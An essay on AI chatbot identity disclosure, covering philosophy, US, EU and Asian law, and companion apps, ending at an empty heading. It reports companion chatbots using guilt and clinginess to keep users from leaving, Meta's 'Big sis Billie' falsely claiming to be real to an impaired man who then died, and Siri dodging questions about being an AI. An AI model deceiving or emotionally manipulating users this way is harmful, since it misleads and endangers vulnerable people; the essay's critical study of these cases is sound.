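Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI does not always address the cause of harm. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes an experiment in which some participants saw an official "AI generated" badge and a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat. Others learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and they could read those instructions in full. The AI notice made practically no difference to how much the chatbot persuaded people, while disclosing its purpose cut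 the effect by about half. A duty to disclose identity would not have required the chatbot to reveal its purpose, which is what these people needed to know.

As for premise 4, a line of text costs almost nothing to display, but the shop will say that it loses trade. It had no claim to sales that depended on customers mistaking the caller for a person, though it has a fairer complaint if customers wrongly expect bad service from an AI. The public also has to pay for enforcement. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) note in *Disclosure By Design*, a paper mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, that notices are technically easy to add but harder to enforce, since there may be no central platform to audit and the deployers may be spread over many countries.

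### When silence deceives

Keeping quiet is usually not lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most common definition of lying requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. On this definition, silence can be a lie only if people have agreed beforehand what it will mean. *Lying and Omissions* (2018) takes the broader view that silence may be a lie wherever others can interpret it as a communication.

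Deception doesn't require a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of an unmarried person wearing a wedding ring and an academic booking a restaurant table as "Dr." in the hope of passing for a richer physician. The name "Jane" works in much the same way. A chat window with no name or picture is closer to withholding information, which the philosopher Thomas Carson distinguishes from both lying and deception in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*.

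Even so, the shop may be deceiving customers if it knows they will assume they are talking to a person anyway. On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something you know or believe to be false. The shop could reply that it caused nothing, because the customer made this assumption before the chat began. But the most common objection to the definition is that a deceiver need not create a new false belief, and that seems right here. A shop that knows about its customers' mistake and words Jane's messages to avoid correcting it is deceiving them.

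Many philosophers also hold that nobody can deceive by accident. On that view, a shop that never considered disclosure would mislead its customers without deceiving them. Those customers would be just as mistaken, so a duty that depended on proving intent would protect few people. A better test is what people expect. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the US Federal Trade Commission can sometimes presume that an omission will give consumers false beliefs, and at other times may require evidence of their expectations. We have such evidence for the policy chatbot, and it suggests that silence misled almost nobody. A survey of Jane's customers might well give the opposite result.

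### From red flags to truthful AI

Walsh based his proposal on an 1865 British law that required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. He thinks that law went too far, and notes that the railways profited from it, but he defends the idea that people have a right to a warning while society adjusts to a new technology. His "Turing Red Flag law" would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and would require the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. He would apply it to chatbots, self-driving cars, poker bots, and even two AIs negotiating over a car for their owners. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) observes that Turing's own imitation game challenges the idea that machines should not be designed to be mistaken for humans.

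The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the case more fiercely in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), comparing AI that passes for human to counterfeit money. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called for laws against both making counterfeit people and passing them on, with "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermarks that would expose them. He worried less about the person who is fooled than about everyone else. Even if people learned to expose the fakes, he expected enormous damage to trust, and he thought democracy would suffer because it depends on informed consent.

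Dennett's argument therefore depends on a prediction about society rather than on premise 2. So far there are examples of people doubting real people, but no good evidence that such doubt is spreading. His comparison with money is also weaker than it looks, because a forged note is worthless to whoever ends up holding it, whereas the refund Jane arranges is real. Only the impression of a person's attention is counterfeit, and customers will differ widely in how much they care about that.

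Some commenters on Daily Nous thought that Dennett had undercut himself, since he had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does. Others replied that having beliefs does not make something a person. The case for a duty to disclose does not depend on who is right, because even if Jane turned out to have a mind, the customer would still be wrong to think it was human.

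In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) start instead from what an AI says. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard does not require proof of an intention to deceive, which is useful when it is unclear whether the speaker has intentions. But it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. Jane could keep quiet about being an AI, or decline to discuss it, but could not say "I'm human".

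Evans and colleagues expect users to make up for such silences by asking questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge an earlier statement misleading. They hope that a refusal to answer would look suspicious. This helps people who already have doubts, but a customer who presumes that Jane is a person has no reason to ask.

Their standard also depends on identity disclosure, as they acknowledge. If AI has to be more truthful than people, an AI that lies can escape the stricter rules by posing as a person. They suggest that governments' efforts to ban such posing might solve the problem.

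### Harm and consent

Premise 3 contains two arguments. The argument from harm is that people lose money, time or peace of mind because they think an AI is a person. Its strength depends on how often that happens, so it is strong for romance fraud and weak for enquiries about lost parcels, and it would weaken if people became good at spotting AI.

The argument from consent is that people are entitled to decide whether to deal with a person or a machine, and that concealment takes this decision away from them even when the service is excellent. Samia Hurst made this kind of criticism of the Zurich experiment. Better detection would not answer it, because a customer who realises after five minutes that they are talking to an AI has already spent that time, and perhaps confided something, without agreeing to deal with a machine. A notice would be redundant only if everyone recognised every AI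 immediately. It is also unclear why customers should have to work this out for themselves.

But people are not entitled to know everything about whoever serves them. A call-centre worker need not reveal their religion, even to a customer who would hang up on hearing it, so anyone arguing for a duty to disclose has to explain why being an AI is different. One reason is that the worker has a private life to protect. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that a human's right to lie may matter more than an AI's. Another reason is that a conversation's value to someone can depend on whether anyone is on the other end, as it did for the many participants who chose a human's empathy even though the AI's replies were rated better. Someone asking about a parcel has much less at stake, and the argument from consent is also weak for them, but it may still be strong enough to justify asking the shop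 for one line of text disclosing the AI.

The argument for disclosure also supports requiring a human alternative along with the notice. Walsh imagines a recorded message that tells callers they are about to interact with an AI and lets them press 1 for a real person. Without that option, callers would know they were dealing with an AI but could only hang up if they objected.

### Cheats and useful fictions

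Fraudsters will ignore a duty to disclose, so it should not be expected to stop them, but that is a poor reason to excuse everyone else. Evans and colleagues argue that if people could easily check whether a system had a certificate of truthfulness, using an uncertified system would itself be a warning sign. A missing disclosure label would not give the same warning, because anyone can leave the label off, and its absence may even make a fraudster's AI more convincing.

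Another objection is that some useful services depend on the user not knowing they are dealing with an AI. Walsh concedes that an AI posing as human might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially, might make a better carer or companion for an elderly person. Evans and colleagues distinguish falsehoods that benefit people who know they are false from those that work only on people who don't. Fiction is the first kind, so a caveat at the start does little harm. For the second kind, such as lies told in undercover police work, they suggest refusing to comment where that is enough, and otherwise allowing narrow exceptions that might require a court order. They also suggest that a system should be truthful about when it might say something false. A user could then agree to talk to a fictional human while knowing it was an AI.

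That solution does not work for a person with dementia who cannot remember the agreement. Walsh is troubled by the prospect of such patients mistaking AI for people, but it would also be unkind to distress them with a reminder every morning. A general duty to disclose probably needs an exception for these patients, with someone other than the company deciding when it applies.

### Will people adapt without a duty?

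Like Levine's truth-default, the presumption that a speaker is human is useful as long as it is usually right. Gausen and colleagues fear that hidden AI could push people into a "mode of suspicion", which would be mentally tiring to keep up. On this view, disclosure lets people keep relying on the presumption by keeping it accurate. An opponent could answer that the presumption is outdated, and that people who expect AI everywhere will be harder to fool.

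Street's account gives some reason to think the habit would change, since people who expect AI should start to guess "AI". But people can adjust only to what they find out, so a customer who never learns that Jane is an AI gets no reason from the conversation to expect AI next time, and has to rely on news and rumour. Street also warns that guesses can become wildly inaccurate when people's beliefs about a setting are wrong.

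Even people who adjusted perfectly would still make many mistakes. Suppose that AI handles 80 of a shop's 100 chats, and that customers know this but can't tell which chats they are. They do best by guessing "AI" every time. They will be right 80 times and wrong about all 20 human agents. If the shop labels its AI chats and customers read the labels, they will be right all 100 times.

Perhaps public education could make a duty to disclose unnecessary. Street would like people to recognise when they have no basis for a judgement and then withhold it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, favour "pre-bunking", in which people see small amounts of AI-generated text and get feedback, so that they learn to question where a text came from. Their 154 participants, who made 918 judgements of news items, could not reliably tell AI text from human text. Participants more familiar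 with fake news did better, with a correlation of 0.35, though this does not show that familiarity was the cause.

Loth and colleagues also report that people improved with exposure, but their evidence is that ratings drifted towards "human" early in each session. That could equally mean that participants became more trusting of everything they read.

A more basic limit of education is that it can teach people general facts, such as how many shops use AI, but not whether a particular speaker is an AI. The shop already knows this and can tell people with a notice, so it would be strange to train the whole public to make better guesses instead.

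### Four possible duties

A duty to disclose could take a weaker or a stronger form, and the weaker forms need less of the argument.

| Duty | Premises it needs | Whom it fails to help |
|---|---|---|
| Always disclose | All five in nearly every setting, or a separate case for a rule without exceptions | People who no longer read notices |
| Disclose where a reasonable person could be misled | All five, but only in the setting concerned | People more trusting than the reasonable person |
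| Answer truthfully when asked | 3, 4 and 5, and that the person asking can't easily tell | People who never think to ask |
| Never claim to be human | None beyond the ordinary rule against lying | People who never ask, or who get an evasive answer |

Walsh's conversation with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, shows how a duty to answer truthfully when asked differs from the weakest duty, which is only to avoid claiming to be human. When he asked whether it was a human, Siri replied that it was an assistant and that nothing else mattered. When he asked "Are you an AI?", it called that a rather personal question. Siri never claimed to be human, so it would have met the weakest duty, but it did not truthfully answer either question.

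Gausen and colleagues argue for a duty to answer truthfully when asked, in addition to notices, because deployers can leave a notice out. They limit the duty to identity queries, which ask directly whether the speaker is a human or an AI. A system must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully, but it may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?" because an AI can play those roles. This leaves room for most role-play, and it is hard to think of an honest business that the duty would harm much.

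However, the duties that are easiest to justify do the least for the people described in premises 1 and 2. Someone who asks Jane "Are you a bot?" has already stopped assuming that Jane is human. If most customers never question that assumption, only a notice will help them, and the evidence best supports a duty to give one wherever a reasonable person could be misled, which would cover Jane but not the policy chatbot.

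The drawback is that companies and regulators would have to argue, setting by setting, about what a reasonable person expects. A rule that requires disclosure everywhere avoids those arguments, but it produces many notices that tell people what they already know, so people stop reading them. It could also stay in force after it is no longer needed. Britain dropped the red flag requirement in 1896, and Walsh accepts that society may one day repeal his law, once AI systems are the norm. A duty tied to what people reasonably expect would not need repealing, because it would lapse in each setting as people there came to expect an AI.

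## What do disclosure laws require?

Legislators have already written versions of most of these duties into law. The general American laws on bots differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose. In California, the duty depends on what the bot's operator intended, in Maine on what a reasonable consumer might think, and in Utah on whether the consumer asks. New Jersey requires disclosure in sales and advertising regardless of these conditions. Several states have separate, stricter laws for companion chatbots.

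### Four state laws

California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, is the oldest of these laws and the hardest to break. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, someone who uses a bot online is liable only if they intend to mislead a person about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, and are trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Using a bot to pose as a happy customer and invent a review would meet all three conditions. Using one to pose as a shop assistant and describe the goods accurately probably would not, because it would mislead customers only about who is speaking.

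The New Jersey Legislature started from similar wording, but a marked-up draft strikes out the phrase about knowingly deceiving people. The final text, *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), prohibits using an online bot in connection with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, or to win support in an election, without clearly disclosing the bot at the outset. This applies whatever the operator intends, and even to bots that nobody would take for a person.

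The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) requires a business to give clear notice only if its chatbot may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that they are dealing with a human. This test is close to the one that the evidence on trust best supports. The law covers speech as well as text, and "any other computer technology" that a business uses in the same way.

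Utah generally requires disclosure only when the consumer asks. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. "Are you a bot?" would count, but "Is Jane your real name?" probably wouldn't. People in occupations that need a state licence or certificate, such as nursing, must disclose the AI without being asked if it collects sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or gives personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a major decision. The original rule for these occupations, in the Utah Code (2024), was not limited to such high-risk uses.

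A business in Utah can also protect itself from enforcement by having its AI identify itself at the start of every conversation and throughout it. This gives cautious companies a reason to provide a notice, even though the law does not require one from an ordinary shop. A company that breaks the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI made the offending statement.

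| Law | Scope | What sets off the duty | When to disclose | Penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 | Online sales and elections | Intent to mislead about identity in order to deceive about content | No set time, but disclosure is a defence | Up to $2,500 per violation | Attorney General |
| New Jersey, 2020 | Online sales, advertising and elections | Use of a bot | At the outset | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 | The state, through the courts |
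| Utah, general rule | Consumer transactions | A clear question from the consumer | When asked | Up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Utah, licensed occupations | High-risk services | Use of generative AI | Before a written exchange or at the start of a spoken one | Up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Maine, 2025 | Trade with consumers | A reasonable consumer might be misled | No set time | Set by the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act | Attorney General |

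The BOT Act sets no penalty of its own. The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) explained that California's Attorney General can seek a $2,500 penalty under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that the act gives deceived customers no right to sue.

### Jane sells a coat

Suppose the shop now uses Jane for sales too. Jane recommends a winter coat, describes it accurately and takes the order, and the customer never asks what Jane is.

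The shop has probably not broken California's BOT Act. Even if it chose the name "Jane" to make customers think they were talking to a person, it did not deceive them about the coat. A prosecutor could argue that "I'm Jane" is part of the content of the communication, but then the act's second condition would add almost nothing to its first. Utah does not require the shop to disclose that Jane is an AI, because nobody asked and selling coats needs no licence.

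In Maine the shop needs a notice if a reasonable consumer might take its assistant, Jane, for a person. Jane's human name and chatty manner make that likely, and the experiments on short text chats suggest that even an attentive customer would have trouble noticing the mistake. If the shop renamed the assistant "CoatBot", it might well no longer need the notice.

In New Jersey the shop must disclose at the outset, but only if Jane counts as a "bot". New Jersey and California both define a bot as an automated online account, which fits a social media profile better than a chat window on the shop's own website. A court could reasonably extend the definition to Jane, since the act expressly applies to websites and to sales, but the shop could dispute that reading.

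So a customer who never asks is likely to get a notice in two of the four states. A shop that sells nationwide may not want four versions of its chat window. It would satisfy all four laws by telling customers at the start, in one prominent line that stays on the screen, that Jane is an AI.

### California's wider duty from 2027

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1609 in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) forbids large businesses from presenting their customer service chatbots as human. A business must also disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, and the operator's intention no longer matters. The disclosure must be in the medium of the conversation, so a spoken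 assistant needs a spoken notice. The law applies to service for prospective customers as well as existing ones, so it can cover a sales assistant like Jane.

The law also gives customers a way to reach a person, much like the recorded message Walsh imagined, which offered callers a real person. When a customer asks for a human during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. A notice alone would be little use to customers who prefer to talk to a person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) supports the requirement with a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

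However, the law covers only businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In an earlier version, the ban on posing as human and the duty to disclose covered anyone operating a customer service chatbot available in California. Lawmakers then narrowed the whole bill to large companies and raised the time allowed for reaching a human from five minutes to fifteen. Sparing small shops the cost of staffing a phone line makes sense, but they can display a line of text as cheaply as large companies can. The change therefore left many customers without the disclosure protections for no obvious reason.

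Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care or billing, and so are credit reporting agencies and some regulated telephone and water services. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company can defend its waiting times by showing that it followed commercially reasonable standards, but that defence does not cover the disclosure duty.

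The BOT Act still covers smaller businesses. A bill to amend it stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

### Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act

The European Union, by contrast, requires disclosure by default. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of its AI Act has applied to any AI system meant to interact directly with people, in commerce or elsewhere. People must be told no later than the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

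The American laws bind whoever uses the bot, while Article 50(1) binds the "provider". The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains that providers must design their systems so that users receive the information. If the shop bought Jane ready-made, the duty falls on the software company that sold it. If the shop commissioned Jane and runs it under its own brand, the shop may be the provider. Training the underlying language model does not by itself make its developer responsible for Jane.

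Placing the duty on providers makes enforcement easier, because one software company may supply thousands of shops and authorities can check its product once. But a shop may be able to change the product, for instance by hiding the notice or giving the assistant a human name and photograph. EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices, could still apply to a shop that did this.

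Whether it is obvious that something is an AI depends on the setting and on how it would appear to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The unlabelled policy chatbot that nearly everyone recognised would probably count as obvious. But a provider should not be able to argue that a careful customer would have recognised Jane as an AI from her prose, since people seldom can. The AI's name, the setting and what people are used to finding there are better evidence of what is obvious than the wording.

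The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began to apply. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls them the Commission's first comprehensive interpretation of Article 50, including how chatbots and AI agents should identify themselves. They are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Those authorities could still disagree about borderline cases, and the EU's courts would make the final decision.

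The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) confirms that it kept the August date for transparency. Article 50(2), a separate rule, requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

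### China and South Korea

Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require a conspicuous label on services that imitate a person in conversation or writing if the public might be confused or misled. Rules in force since September 2025 also require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. China therefore regulates AI output as well as interactions with AI, so a message may carry a label even when the reader already knows that AI generated it.

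South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires businesses that offer products or services based on generative AI to tell users so in advance. Like the EU's rule, it applies whether or not a user asks or the company has bad intentions. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

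### Impersonation and AI voices

American federal law deals mainly with false claims to be a particular person or organization. An FTC rule in force since April 2024 prohibits posing as a government agency or a business, or falsely claiming to be affiliated with one. It applies equally to a human fraudster and an AI, and courts can order violators to pay penalties and refund victims. The rule would cover a bot that pretends to work for a bank, but not Jane, who really does act for the shop.

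The FTC's impersonation rule does not cover a scammer who clones a grandson's voice, because it applies only to the impersonation of businesses and government agencies. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also considered making companies liable if they supply tools that they know, or have reason to know, impostors will use. That could apply to suppliers of voice-cloning software, who are easier to find than the fraudsters.

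In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated phone calls. A business generally needs a person's consent before calling them with such a voice, and it must say on the call who is responsible for it. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

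This rule comes closer than the disclosure laws to meeting the argument from consent, because the business has to ask before the conversation starts. But people can give that consent on a form they barely read, and the business can then lawfully call them without disclosing that the voice is artificial. The FCC proposed requiring that disclosure in August 2024. The rule also covers only calls the business makes, so it doesn't protect a customer who calls the shop and reaches a spoken version of Jane.

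### Enforcement so far

There seem to be no published cases of California penalising anyone under the BOT Act in more than seven years, or of penalties under the New Jersey, Utah and Maine laws. Article 50(1) has applied for only four months, so its lack of reported fines means little.

Compliance might explain part of the lack of known enforcement cases, since a company with lawyers can easily add a notice. But the laws are also hard to enforce. California has to prove what the operator intended, the fines for a single violation are small, and most of the enforcers are state officials with many other duties.

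Disclosure laws are also hard to enforce because consumer protection agencies rely heavily on complaints, and customers who don't realise they are talking to an AI won't complain. Those who do complain will often have mistaken a real person for an AI, at least where AI is still rare. Regulators would do better to ask companies for their contracts with chatbot suppliers, or to pose as customers and then require the company to disclose whether a person or an AI answered.

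Authorities have acted when an artificial voice was part of a more familiar offence. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, which would have been illegal even if a human impressionist had voiced the message.

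The lack of cases also leaves the key terms untested. No court has settled how literally to read California's reference to deceiving people about content, or whether a first name is enough to mislead a reasonable consumer in Maine, so companies have to rely on their lawyers' predictions.

### Has federal action displaced the state laws?

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules.

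An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Displacing these laws would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and none of these seems to have affected the general disclosure laws so far. States have also kept legislating. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists bills from the 2026 session for employers, advertisers, online platforms, healthcare providers and chatbot companies, among others. After Newsom had signed or vetoed them, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) still described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance".

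Federal action could strengthen disclosure. The Senate committee's analysis of AB 1609 mentions a bill by two US senators that would make call-centre agents immediately disclose their location, or whether they are AI, and transfer customers to an American call centre on request. Congress has not passed the bill. If it did, customers in every state would gain some protection, though how much would depend on whether the bill left stricter state laws in place.

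### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A company could argue that a disclosure law forces it to deliver the government's message, and that customers may punish it for doing so, as they did in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

The usual reply relies on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer whose advertisements promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require advertisements to disclose those costs. Under this precedent, states may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. The statement "You are chatting with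 an AI" is true, short and hard to call controversial.

In a later case, *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court blocked a California law that required unlicensed pregnancy centres to post a notice that they were unlicensed, partly because the state had shown only a hypothetical risk that people would be misled. A state defending a bot law would therefore want proof that people mistake the bots it covers for humans. The evidence is good for short text chats with a human persona but poor for assistants that nobody takes for a person. Maine's law and AB 1609 require disclosure only where people might be misled, so they should be easier to defend than New Jersey's, which applies even when a bot misleads no one.

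The objection is much stronger for politics. *Zauderer* concerns commercial speech, but the Californian and New Jersey laws also cover messages meant to influence elections, and the Court held in 1995 that people have a right to hand out anonymous political leaflets. Someone who uses a bot to post their own opinions could claim similar protection, although a label that reads "bot" need not name them. In 1988 the Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached the charity, but it said a state could still make them disclose that they were professionals. States may therefore be able to require speakers to disclose what kind of speaker they are, even where they can't require more detailed disclosures.

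Enforcing such a rule could still threaten people's anonymity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) describes an early version of the BOT Act that would have required online platforms to let users report undisclosed bots and to respond quickly to those reports. EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that part of the original bill would have threatened anonymity and led platforms to take down lawful posts by humans, and lawmakers removed that part. EFF was right to worry, because an anonymous user wrongly accused of being a bot might have to reveal who they are to prove they are human.

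## Is a reminder enough for users of companion chatbots?

A companion chatbot keeps up an ongoing, human-like relationship with its user, as a friend, a mentor or a lover. Its users seldom make the same mistake as Jane's customer, because they picked an app such as Replika or Character.ai in order to talk to an AI. The companies are open about the chatbot being an AI. For example, *Beyond humanism* quotes Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares".

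Suppose a woman has talked every evening for a year to a companion chatbot called Leo. She knows that Leo is software, but she may still take what he says as honest and believe him when he writes that he missed her today. A notice that Leo is an AI would repeat what she already knows without correcting her mistaken belief that he missed her.

### Why knowing may not be enough

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the simple chatbot that Jones and Bergen included in their Turing test. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The ELIZA effect is now the name for people's tendency to credit software with understanding or feeling because of the words it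 produces, even when they know how simply it produces them.

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford found that people treat computers as social actors, applying the habits of social life to them. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used another one, much as people are kinder about someone's work to their face. Nass thought that people follow such habits without reflection, so they can be polite to a machine without believing that it has feelings. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2023 she did not find the effect, perhaps because people have grown used to desktop computers. They may get used to companion chatbots too, although these can say they are lonely, which desktop computers did not do.

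People still say goodbye to chatbots, though they could just close the program. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, and in about 12% of conversations with each of two newer companions. People were more likely to say goodbye the more messages they had exchanged, and more than half did in the longest conversations.

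People can also be attached to a companion they know is software. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. When an update made the chatbot less warm, the user reacted with something like grief, despite recognising that it was not human. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), some Replika users felt morally responsible for their companions, whether or not they believed the companions had human-like abilities. People who post about a companion or agree to an interview are probably more attached than most, so it is hard to say how common such attachment is.

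Companion chatbots have features that ELIZA lacked. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, singles out replies that fit what the user has just said, memory of earlier conversations, and a character that seems to have an inner life. When the character acts sad or jealous, or claims to need the user, the attachment can feel mutual.

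If people respond to these features out of habit, correcting their beliefs about what the companion is may not change their response much. A reminder may therefore have less effect here than the notice in Jane's chat window, which gives customers new information.

### What a month of chatting did

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on extended use, which used ChatGPT rather than a companion app. The researchers asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

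Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group in the experiment used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

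Participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot. Surprisingly, those given the engaging voice became less dependent than those who used text, though one might expect a warmer, more human-like chatbot to increase dependence. However, the analysis compared people who spent the same amount of time chatting, and the engaging voice led people to chat for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4). The advantages of voice also faded among heavy users.

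More than 70% of the participants had never used a companion, and after a week their average dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about someone who has spent a year with Leo. The evidence on companions themselves is mostly correlational. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which people who found a companion more human-like and more personalised were also more attached to it. The review also notes that early testers of GPT-4o's voice mode said things to it such as "This is our last day together", although they were testing an AI model and almost certainly knew what it was.

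### When users try to leave

Companies that run companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, and they collected 1,200 of these farewells. In 37% of them, the companion responded with one of six manipulative tactics. For example, it tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), tempted the user to stay with a secret or a selfie, or described physically holding the user back.

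Software wrote these farewells after conversations of only a few minutes, although the paper's summary calls them "real". The 37% figure is good evidence of how the apps treated newcomers in 2025, but they could treat someone who has stayed for a year better or worse.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by as much as 14 times. Presumably few people write much after a plain goodbye, so even a 14-fold increase may be only a handful of messages. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

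A second experiment also suggests that many people dislike this manner. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) simulated 2,240 conversations showing 16 chatbot behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, and had people rate simulated and real conversations. Companionship behaviours made chatbots seem less likeable, less human-like and less trustworthy. However, the raters were reading other people's conversations, and might have reacted differently to the same behaviours in their own.

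None of the tactics that companion chatbots use when a user says goodbye depends on the user thinking the chatbot is human. Someone can read a notice that the chatbot is an AI, say goodnight, and still feel guilty when it begs for five more minutes.

### Big sis Billie

In one case a chatbot did claim to be a real person. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mind had been failing since a stroke, had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot based on a persona the company had created with Kendall Jenner. According to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), the chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He set off in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, fell on the way, and died of his injuries a few days later.

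Reuters found that the chat did show the letters "AI" in small type under Billie's name and a line at the top saying that AI had generated the messages, though the first few texts pushed that line off the screen. The chatbot, which Wongbandue had come to trust, then sent him a series of messages that contradicted these disclosures.

Meta said that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", according to RNZ's (2025) republication of the investigation. It would not say why it let chatbots claim to be real people when talking to users. Wongbandue's daughter said she could understand a company trying to hold someone's attention to sell them something, but "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane".

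No one can know whether an hourly reminder would have stopped a man with his impairments from going. But a rule against the chatbot's claim would have addressed the statement he acted on, whereas a reminder would only have competed with it.

### What the companion laws require

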